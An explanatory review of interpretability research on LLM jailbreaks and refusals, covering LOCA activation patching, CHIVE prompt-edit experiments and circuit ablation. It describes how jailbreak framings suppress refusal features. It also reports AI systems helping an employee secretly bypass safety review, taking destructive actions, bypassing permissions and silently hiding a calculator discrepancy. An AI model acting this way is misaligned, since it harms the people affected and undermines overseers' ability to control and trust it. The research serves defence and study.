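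LOCA, from "local" and "causal", is Kumar and Ahuja's method for explaining a single jailbreak. It starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then searches for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that restore the refusal. Each change is an activation patch from the refused request that alters only one sparse autoencoder feature at one token.

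Activation patching normally needs two prompts with the same structure, such as the Dallas and Oakland prompts. A jailbreak can be many times longer than the request it contains, so LOCA repeats the plain request's activations to match the jailbreak's length. For example, if the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 600, each activation from the request is used for 60 tokens of the jailbreak. If the jailbreak is shorter, LOCA skips some of the request's activations. The fixed tokens after the user's text are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

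When Kumar and Ahuja instead matched the tokens within the requests at random, LOCA worked about as well. They suspect that most tokens in the plain request carry similar information about safety. This makes the method robust, but a patch on a particular word in the jailbreak doesn't come from a corresponding word in the plain request.

Testing every possible patch would take far too long, because 600 tokens and 125,000 features allow 75 million of them. LOCA estimates their effects instead. It first measures the gap between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to each prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathcal{L}$. If $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ is the matching activation from the plain request and $v$ is the direction of a feature, the score of a patch is

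$$\text{score}(i, v) = (\nabla_{h_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot v)\,\big((h'_i - h_i) \cdot v\big)$$

The first factor is the slope, or how quickly the gap changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction. The second is how far the patch would move the activation. If one feature has a slope of −0.5 and the patch would raise its strength by 2, its score is −1, meaning the patch is predicted to reduce the gap by about 1. Another feature has a steeper slope of −2, but its strength differs by only 0.1 between the prompts, so its score is −0.2. LOCA would patch the first feature.

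The search then proceeds as follows:

1. LOCA calculates the score of every combination of token and feature, and picks the most negative.
2. It replaces the activation's strength along that feature's direction with the strength from the plain request, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.
3. It runs the model from that layer onwards to get the new probabilities.
4. It recalculates all the scores and repeats the process, up to 20 times in the experiments.

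The scores are calculated as if the slope stays the same when the activation changes, which isn't true of a neural network. Across 28,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, with larger errors in the earliest layer tested.

Recalculating the scores addresses Kumar and Ahuja's objection that earlier methods rank all the features at once. If two features do the same job, patching the second may achieve little after LOCA has patched the first, and the new scores will reflect this. In Gemma 2 2B, LOCA did worse when it ranked the patches only once, or when it also averaged the slopes over all tokens.

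### How many changes did it take?

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the dataset Kirch and colleagues built. They set aside a random 20% for testing and kept the cases in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak.

| Model | Eligible jailbreaks | Changes needed, on average | Layers where this applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
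| Gemma 3 27B | 438, of which 140 tested | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 10 | By layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 | By layer 10 |

The paper's main result is an average of about six changes in Llama. It isn't clear how many jailbreaks this average covers. The text gives the numbers in the table, but the caption to the main results for Llama and Gemma 3 mentions only 50 requests. The selection also favours methods that often succeed, so the averages may not apply to rarer kinds of jailbreak. When LOCA failed to restore a refusal within 20 changes, Kumar and Ahuja counted the case as 20, which lowers the average wherever this happened.

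They compared LOCA with adapted versions of the methods by Lee and colleagues and by Yeo and colleagues, which usually failed to restore a refusal even after 20 changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those methods' designers wanted features for steering across a whole prompt, not for patching single tokens. But the failure is still a useful control, because it shows that 20 plausible changes usually aren't enough to stop a jailbreak, so LOCA's choice of changes matters.

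### One jailbreak at two depths

LOCA produces a list of features and tokens, which a person must then interpret. Kumar and Ahuja did this in detail for one jailbreak, framed in the language of software development, that got Llama to answer a request about acquiring firearms illegally.

Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. The first raised a feature that is active after harmful requests, at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. The second lowered a feature that is active after requests to write code, at a punctuation mark near the end of the jailbreak. The model's probabilities for how to begin its reply had a divergence of 0.77 from those for the plain request after the first change, and 0.04 once the second was added, so the two sets of probabilities were then nearly the same. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a feature linked to harmful requests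 and made the request resemble a harmless one about code.

The second change is more informative. The bleach experiments suggest that raising a "harmful request" feature just before the reply would probably make a model refuse regardless of how the jailbreak worked. The code feature reveals something specific about this jailbreak, since a different framing might not have activated it.

At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes to repair the same jailbreak:

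| Change | When the feature is usually active |
|---|---|
| Lowered | On generic text, with no clear pattern |
| Lowered | On text about newsletters, cookies and logging in to websites |
| Lowered at two different tokens | On full stops in text about chemical companies |
| Raised | After generally harmless questions in a chat |

The last change completed the repair, but its effect contradicts the feature's label, because raising a feature for harmless questions should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature, and the way LOCA works supports this. A patch can only set a feature to its strength on the plain request, so this feature must have been stronger on that openly harmful request than on the disguised one. That shouldn't happen if the feature represented only harmless questions.

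It would be hard to guess the explanation at layer 11 from the five changes at layer 3. Both sets of changes restore the refusal, and both may be accurate, since the model could turn vague early signals into clearer ones by layer 11. But the choice of layer involves a trade-off. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changes tokens in the user's prompt, where the jailbreak has its first effects, but the features are hard to interpret. In the middle layers, it relies more on punctuation and the fixed tokens after the prompt, and the features are easier to interpret but closer to the refusal itself.

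Kumar and Ahuja say that interpreting the early layers of Llama was slow and error-prone. So although LOCA may be able to find repairs for hundreds of jailbreaks automatically, it doesn't yet produce hundreds of explanations that a developer could read.

### Judging a refusal by its first token

LOCA counts a repair as successful if the first token of the reply then matches the first token of the model's refusal of the plain request. This is quick to check but can be wrong. In 10% of Llama's eligible cases (102 of 1,018) and 5.5% of Gemma 2 2B's (82 of 1,504), the model's answer to the jailbreak already began with the same word as its refusal, such as "I". In one case, the reply opened with a refusal and then answered the request anyway. LOCA can do little about such jailbreaks because the first tokens hardly differ to begin with. Kumar and Ahuja point out that these cases are concentrated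 in a few methods, so researchers can largely predict where the test will fail.

A repaired reply could also start like a refusal and end as an answer. To check for this, Kumar and Ahuja generated full replies for 50 of Llama's jailbreaks and used an automated grader to judge whether those replies were harmful. At every layer tested, fewer jailbreaks succeeded after LOCA's changes than after those of the other two methods. The researchers made all 20 changes before generating these replies, so the check supports LOCA's choice of features but doesn't show that six changes are enough to make Llama refuse for a whole reply.

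### A repair is not necessarily a cause

Even if the model refused throughout its reply, LOCA's changes might not identify what made the jailbreak work. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0, and the plain request scores 4. A jailbreak weakens ten features, and weakening each one lowers the score by 0.5, so the score falls to −1 and the model answers. Restoring any three of them raises the score to 0.5, and the model refuses again.

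A method that looks for the smallest repair would list three features. But the jailbreak needed to weaken at least eight to succeed, because weakening only seven would have left the score at 0.5. All 120 possible sets of three from the ten features also repair the jailbreak equally well. An investigator given one of these sets could easily conclude that the jailbreak worked by weakening those three features, when the other seven mattered just as much.

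The smallest repair is most misleading when a jailbreak only just succeeds. If the score had fallen to −0.1 instead of −1, restoring one feature would have been enough, no matter how many features the jailbreak had weakened. The number of changes therefore depends on both how close the model was to refusing and how complicated the jailbreak was.

LOCA does have an advantage over ordinary steering, because it can't push a feature to an arbitrary strength. Every patch uses a value that occurred on the plain request, so each change undoes a difference between two real runs of the model. But the two prompts differ in many ways that may have nothing to do with why the jailbreak succeeded, such as length and topic. Undoing an irrelevant difference could still raise the refusal score enough to make the model refuse.

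Researchers could better test whether the two features caused the jailbreak by making the same changes in reverse. They would copy the two features from the jailbreak into the model's run on the plain request and see whether the model answered. If it did, those two differences would be enough to produce the jailbreak's effect. If it still refused, the jailbreak must have depended on something else as well. In the example with ten features, this test would show that weakening three features is not enough, since it lowers the score only from 4 to 2.5. Kumar and Ahuja test only whether their changes restore refusals.

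### Thirty prompts and four failed repairs

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reports a smaller study in which no repair worked. The researchers tried 30 attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat, and four succeeded. They paired each attack with a harmless prompt, drew an attribution graph for each, and matched similar features between the two graphs. They then measured the difference between the graphs in four ways and compared each measure with whether the attack had succeeded.

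| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph deviation | The share of features without a match in the other graph | 0.210 | 0.264 |
| Safety suppression | The number of features that lose more than half their strength under attack | −0.127 | 0.503 |
| Attack emergence | The number of features that appear only under attack | 0.163 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | The average change in the 20 strongest paths through the harmless prompt's graph | 0.461 | 0.010 |

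A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Researchers often accept results below 0.05, but testing four measures gives four chances of a lucky result. A common correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the p-value for path rerouting is only just below that. Only four attacks succeeded, so a different outcome for one or two of them could change the result considerably.

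The correlation also weakened, to 0.213 (p = 0.258), when the researchers extended their graphs from the first 6 layers to the first 16. They blame poor transcoders in some of the added layers, but by their own figures, some transcoders in the original six were also poor. The one for layer 3 explained only 21% of the variance, the lowest share in the model, and the one for layer 5 explained 44%.

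An appendix describes a larger sample of 500 pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting was zero for every pair. The harmless prompts were unrelated to the attacks, so the two graphs in each pair shared almost no features and had no common paths to compare. The larger sample therefore neither supports nor contradicts the original correlation. It does show that the measure depends on pairing an attack with a harmless prompt on a related topic. Even among the original 30 attacks, the correlation came mainly from those that moved from a harmless topic to a related harmful one.

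The choice of harmless prompts also undermines the paper's claim that the lack of correlation is evidence against jailbreaks switching off safety features. A question about baking a cake is unlikely to activate safety features, so an attack can't suppress them relative to that prompt. The measure mostly counts features that were active because of the harmless topic. To test for suppression, the researchers would have needed the plain version of the harmful request, which Ball and colleagues and Kumar and Ahuja both used.

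For the repairs, the researchers set to zero the three features that had emerged most strongly in each successful attack. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, so that others compensate for the missing ones. The choice of features may also explain the failure, because they were selected by how active they were, not by how much they affected the reply, and the three made up only about 15% of the emerged activity. The researchers also only removed features, so they couldn't restore a refusal feature that the attack had suppressed.

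LOCA avoids these limitations, which may be why it succeeded with a handful of changes, although the two studies used different models and attacks. The three features may still have contributed to the jailbreaks even though the repairs failed, since a feature can contribute to an outcome that would have happened without it. In the example with ten weakened features, restoring two of them would leave the score at 0 and the model would still answer, even though both had helped the jailbreak.

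## Testing explanations by changing the prompt

LOCA searches inside a model for changes that would reverse its reply. Editing the prompt and running the model again is usually easier, and someone with a good explanation of the original reply should be able to predict the result. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three interpretability tools improve such predictions. They built a system called CHIVE that finds odd replies and investigates them automatically, so the test covers thousands of edits instead of a few selected cases.

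### Why Gemma got a range wrong

One of the odd replies came from Gemma 3 27B, which had to explain a 50-line animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Of its 30 replies, 26 contained this kind of mistake, even though they described the individual steps correctly.

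The obvious suspects are the parameter names, since `max` is not the maximum and the function uses it as a multiplier. CHIVE tested this and several other explanations:

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
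| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

The names clearly matter, and it takes both to produce the error at a high rate. Renaming `min` helped more than we would expect if `max` alone were responsible. Other names can have a similar effect, since Gemma still made the error in more than half of its replies with `upper` and `lower`.

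Other rows are less clear. The comment reduced wrong replies from 26 to 22 out of 30, which could easily be chance. Asking for bugs halved the error rate, but CHIVE's report lists this experiment as evidence against the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code. An effect of this size doesn't refute that idea, though it may still be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of the edits to score the tools.

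The experiments explain why Gemma gave the wrong range instead of the right one without examining activations, but they don't identify the mechanism. Gemma might have inferred what the function does as soon as it processed the names, or it might have computed the right range and then failed to carry it into the summary.

### Turning investigations into predictions

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It runs the model being studied 30 times on each of several thousand prompts. Most are real conversations between users and chatbots.
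2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single reply.
3. An Opus agent investigates the cause with 5 to 15 experiments, and usually at least 10 when the results will be used to test tools. In each one, it edits the prompt and generates another 30 replies. A different model answers the same yes-or-no question about every reply, which makes the rates comparable.
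4. A judging model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE discards the poorly supported ones.

A CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars, not counting the cost of running the model under study, so a developer with hundreds of strange replies could afford to investigate all of them. An attribution graph can show internal steps that CHIVE can't, but a trained researcher has to study each graph.

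For each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues converted up to four experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. For the range error, "renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` matters" is true, because the rate changed by 83 points, and "removing the rest of the script matters" is false. The edits that used `upper` and `lower` or asked for bugs can't be used, because they changed the rate by 30 and 43 points. Excluding edits with moderate effects makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes cases that are probably harder to predict.

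The false claims are still plausible, since each comes from an explanation the investigator thought worth testing. The researchers also removed claims that named a vague cause, relied on an edit that changed several things at once, or had results that didn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3 8B. Because a language model helped with the filtering, they repeated the comparison on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma and reached the same conclusion.

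### Were these hallucinations or refusals?

CHIVE looks for any unexpected behaviour, and the paper doesn't count how many cases were hallucinations or refusals. The range error and several of the other examples are false statements presented as fact. Gemma recommended MiniLM as the best small model for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. In another case, a model invented a file name because the developer had told it to reply in a fixed format with no other text.

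*Sample binary causal claims*, an undated page of examples on Karvonen's website, describes a similar case. A user's code defined a field called `relatedReviews`, and the model told the user to access it as `related_reviews`, which would have crashed the program. It did this in 22 of 30 replies, but never when the field was called `xyzFooBar`. The page's explanation is that the model was "correcting" the name to fit a common naming convention, which it couldn't do with a meaningless name.

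Many of these mistakes depend on details of the prompt that an editor can change. The false citation to Karpathy depended more on what Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned about him. Replacing his name would show that the name mattered, but not whether the model had recognised it without having learned which papers he wrote. CHIVE is therefore better suited to hallucinations that depend on details of the prompt than to ones like this.

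In one case that resembles a jailbreak, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". None of the cases described in the paper is clearly a refusal, so its results provide little evidence about how well the tools would explain a refusal.

### Three ways to describe activations

The test compares predictors, which are language models that estimate the probability that a claim is true. One predictor sees only the transcript, meaning the prompt and the reply. The others can also use a tool up to five times to examine the activations of the model being studied. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had worked in earlier studies:

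- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The predictor picks a stretch of the transcript and asks a question in ordinary English.
- A natural-language autoencoder is trained to write a description of a single activation. The predictor doesn't ask it anything, but chooses up to 32 tokens at a time and receives a description for each.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active. The predictor again chooses up to 32 tokens and receives the 15 strongest features at each, with their labels.

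The first two tools produce sentences instead of a list of labels, which removes some of the work of interpreting features. But a fluent sentence can still misdescribe an activation, just as a label can misdescribe a feature.

The main score is AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of true claims from false ones gives 1. For the claims about Gemma, the scores were:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
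|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Opus and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with and without the tools, while Gemini did much worse with two of them. The predictors scored well below 1 with the transcript alone, so there was room for improvement, although the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them.

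The researchers varied the test in several ways, but none produced an improvement. They changed how many times Opus could use a tool and how many tokens it could examine, and had another model optimise the instructions overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3 8B, with and without written reasoning. Mills and colleagues reported a similar negative result for ALMANACS in 2023, although they used questions written for the purpose, while CHIVE's cases come mostly from real conversations.

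### The missing causal link

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than 80% of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. As a result, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool made Opus more likely to predict no effect in general, without helping it tell which edits mattered.

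Karvonen and colleagues think this happens because the tools' output nearly always describes both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. They checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 true claims that a feature of the prompt causes a behaviour. A judging model found an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of them, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

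Weaker hints were more common. The judging model found at least one for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the hints contain some information about whether a claim is true. But the hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript alone on the same claims. Adding the hints to the transcript raised the score by only 0.001, because nearly everything useful in them was already visible in the transcript.

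The range error is one of the cases where the tool helped. Karvonen and colleagues report in a blog post about the study that the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor infer that the names had caused Gemma's error. The predictor still had to work out the cause itself, because the description would also fit a model that had misread the arithmetic and then described its mistake in the usual words.

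In another case, such an inference failed. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a live-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, and lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default stopped the behaviour completely.

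The descriptions in that case may have been accurate. Gemma could have represented xQc as a famous streamer while copying the name from the other tool. Probes have the same limitation, but it may be easier to overlook when the description is in plain sentences.

The tools did sometimes reveal a cause that wasn't obvious from the transcript. In one case, a user pasted in code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma wrongly explained part of it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which someone reading the transcript might have blamed. This suggested that Gemma had memorised an association with that one fragment. With the descriptions, the predictor's probability for the correct answer rose from 0.25 to 0.72. Across all the claims, such successes were offset by cases in which the tool gave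 no useful information or misled the predictor.

### Limits of the result

All three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering, activation patching and other interventions because a predictor that can change the model can come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. So the result isn't evidence against the interventions on the bleach refusal or the patches LOCA found. If anything, it supports the view that a description of activations should be tested with an intervention before anyone treats it as an explanation.

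The study also doesn't settle whether the missing link is absent from activations or only hard to extract from them. Researchers might need the weights or a circuit to find it, or just better tools for reading activations. Anthropic found a related difficulty in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours. Tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone often failed to help the agent using them, perhaps because it couldn't separate the useful evidence from the rest.

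In that collection, interpretability tools did help on some of the easier models. Hidden behaviours of this kind may be unusually easy to find. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a particular word secret, the word may be active inside the model even when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for active concepts that don't belong in the conversation. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stood out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues examine whether common ways of training such models make interpretability unrealistically easy. They conclude that the results depend strongly on the training method.

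Most of CHIVE's behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations and suit the tools better. But they consider failure on simple, checkable cases a discouraging sign for harder ones.

Anyone who can run the model can see what an edit to the prompt does, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Interpretability is most valuable when no such check is possible. In a comment on the paper's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of its authors gives two examples. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and researchers may be unable to write a realistic enough version to find out. Or a model may give answers with flaws too subtle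 for people to notice. The author calls CHIVE a fair test on which the tools could have helped, but not the kind of case in which interpretability looked most promising.

The first example resembles the case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing tests. The steering experiment in that case provided causal evidence where editing the prompt would have been difficult, but it did so by intervening on the model.

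### When a model won't give its reasons

Asking the model is another way to find out why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test that controls what a model reveals when asked. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules for answering yes or no. Each prompt listed ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. For instance, a model deciding whether to break a safety policy might say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70.

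The researchers trained some models to state their real reasons and others to give no reasons. A third group confidently cited facts that had nothing to do with the rule. GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and tried to work out the rule. Another model used that proposed rule to predict decisions on new prompts. The accuracies were:

| Information besides the ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
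|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it gave its true reasons. Otherwise, the best methods used gradients, which measure how quickly the model's preference for yes over no would change if part of the input changed slightly. Relevance patching is a refined method of this kind. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing brought no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues describe all the tools other than the gradient methods as within about one point of using the decisions alone, but in their figures circuit tracing was up to 2.3 points worse.

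They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $X$ a new prompt, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is

$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the answer beyond what the other information reveals. If $I$ were 0.005, in units based on natural logarithms, the gain could not exceed 5 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what is already known, $I$ is 0 and it can't help at all. The same reasoning applies to the hints in CHIVE, which contained information about the right answer but added almost nothing to the transcript.

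The hidden rules allowed a more direct check of what each tool measures. For one set of models, the researchers examined why a tool's importance scores varied across the facts in the prompt. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but at most about 2% with the methods that didn't use gradients. Some of those methods gave scores that depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it to decide. Combining sparse autoencoder features with gradients removed this bias but also lost the information about the rule.

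This agrees with CHIVE's diagnosis that tools that report what a model represents can miss what the model does with that information. Gradients are closer to a prediction about an edit, since they estimate the effect of a small change in the input. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradients, so we don't know whether they would help with naturally occurring behaviour.

The benefit in *Pando* was also modest. Relevance patching added about ten points when there were three example decisions instead of ten and the model gave no reasons or false ones. The advantage shrank with more decisions. An automated research agent tried 78 variants over about a day and found only small further gains. The models were small and their rules used clearly labelled facts, so real behaviour may be harder to explain.

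### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might try to train models to give true reasons for their behavior, since these are useful, but they can't rely on a model's written reasoning to be complete. Qwen3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and the model mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

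Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on tens of thousands of CHIVE's claims. After each reply, the model had to say whether a given edit would have changed its behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

The training also helped on a task it hadn't included. Users described a dispute, gave their opinion of who was at fault and asked for the model's verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have reached a different verdict without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B always said yes. Afterwards it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and only 9% of the cases where it hadn't. It did less well on exam questions with a suggested answer, saying yes in 83% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer and 53%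 of the cases where it hadn't.

Models can more easily confirm or reject a proposed cause than name the cause themselves. The researchers also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, then gave these explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A user who asks such a model why it made a mistake could therefore end up worse informed than if they had read the original reply carefully.

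It is also unclear whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles. The models seem to have learned general patterns in the target's behaviour, which another model can learn too.

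Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe their own features, the causal structure of their activations and the influence of particular input tokens. A model generally explained itself better than another model with the same training could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need more training on CHIVE's varied cases before any private knowledge becomes useful.

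Li and colleagues checked explanations against the outputs of existing interpretability methods. A model trained on those outputs can learn to reproduce the methods' mistakes. CHIVE's answers come from running the model, so they are more reliable, but they cover only the effects of editing prompts.

### Explanations in system cards

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Two of these were among the tools that didn't help in the CHIVE study.

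Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains the kind of claim these tools are used to support. It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicate it is aware that the actions are transgressive while it takes them. If this is correct, it rules out the explanation that the model failed to recognise what it was doing.

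But awareness of this kind doesn't explain why the model acted. A model reading a description of a destructive command may represent the command as destructive even if that has no effect on what it does next. To show that the awareness affected the model's action, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model acted differently.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss a similar claim from a recent card, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Although this sounds like a statement about the model's internal state, it is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. An obvious test would be to add a rule against bypassing permissions. If the model still bypassed them, that would be evidence against the explanation. If it stopped, the explanation would still be uncertain, because an explicit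 ban might work however the model had viewed the bypass before.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers often take readings after the model has acted, when the model may represent its past deception even if it never intended to deceive. They also report that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what someone could conclude from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

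They made this kind of comparison for four examples from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that introduced natural-language autoencoders. In one example, which is close to a hallucination, a model used a calculator that returned a wrong answer, then reported the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Researchers concluded from the autoencoder's output that the model had worked out the answer while reading the problem and had trusted its own result over the calculator's.

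Karvonen and colleagues tested whether finding this explanation required a tool by describing the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without mentioning the cause. They asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. Both models gave this explanation as their first guess every time. For each of the four examples, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test was small, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

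Even a correct guess has to be confirmed, and the tool may have been more useful for that than for suggesting the explanation. If the model already represented the right answer before the calculator returned its result, that supports the claim that the model had worked it out. It doesn't show that the model reported its own answer because it trusted that answer more than the calculator's. Researchers could test this second claim by making the problem gradually harder, until the model could no longer solve it without the calculator. If the explanation is right, the model should then start repeating the calculator's wrong answers.

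## What a partial explanation can be used for

Nearly every explanation of a jailbreak or refusal so far leaves out a large part of the mechanism. How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. An attacker needs to find only one change to a prompt that gets the model to answer. A defender has to stop many attacks, including ones nobody has tried yet, without blocking ordinary users. Someone vouching for a model's safety, for example to a regulator before release, must also know what the explanation leaves out, because the missing part could produce a dangerous answer.

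Suppose a model has five weaknesses that each make a jailbreak possible, and researchers have explained one of them. An attacker can exploit that one, but a defender who repairs it still has to find the other four. An assessor who doesn't know about those four may approve the model because the repair worked.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer through.

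There is already some evidence that incomplete explanations help attackers. Lindsey and colleagues used their graph of the puzzle jailbreak to find a prompt change that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, strengthened both attacks and defences using causal analysis of readable prompt features rather than activations.

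### Removing a jailbreak circuit

In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of Llama 2 7B Chat that makes it start answering a jailbreak. They used 100 jailbreak prompts and a method that learns which of the model's 1.6 million connections are enough to predict the start of the reply. The resulting circuit contained 5% of the connections, or about 80,000, which is far too many for a person to read as an explanation.

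To test a defence based on the circuit, they set its connections to zero while the model generated the first token of its reply, then used the intact model to generate the rest. For comparison, they also started replies with a random token.

| How the reply started | Refusals, hacking and theft prompts | Refusals, broader set of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Ablated model, circuit learned from one answer token | 36% | 54% |
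| Ablated model, circuit learned from three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

The random token is a useful baseline because it shows that more than a quarter of these jailbreaks fail if anything disturbs the start of the reply. The best circuit did clearly better than the random token on the broader set. But the test set had only 50 prompts, so the difference between 28% and 36% is four prompts.

This procedure changes how the model starts its reply but doesn't detect jailbreaks, despite the paper's title. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't try it on ordinary prompts, so we don't know how many harmless requests it would make the model refuse. A chatbot forced to start every reply with "I cannot" would probably score close to 100% on the same test, but it would be useless.

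The ablated model's output is another reason for caution. It often began with repeated tokens and was nearly always the same text, and the model's whole replies were nonsense. The ablation may therefore push the model towards one standard opening regardless of the prompt, instead of removing something specific to jailbreaks.

### Restoring features that jailbreaks weaken

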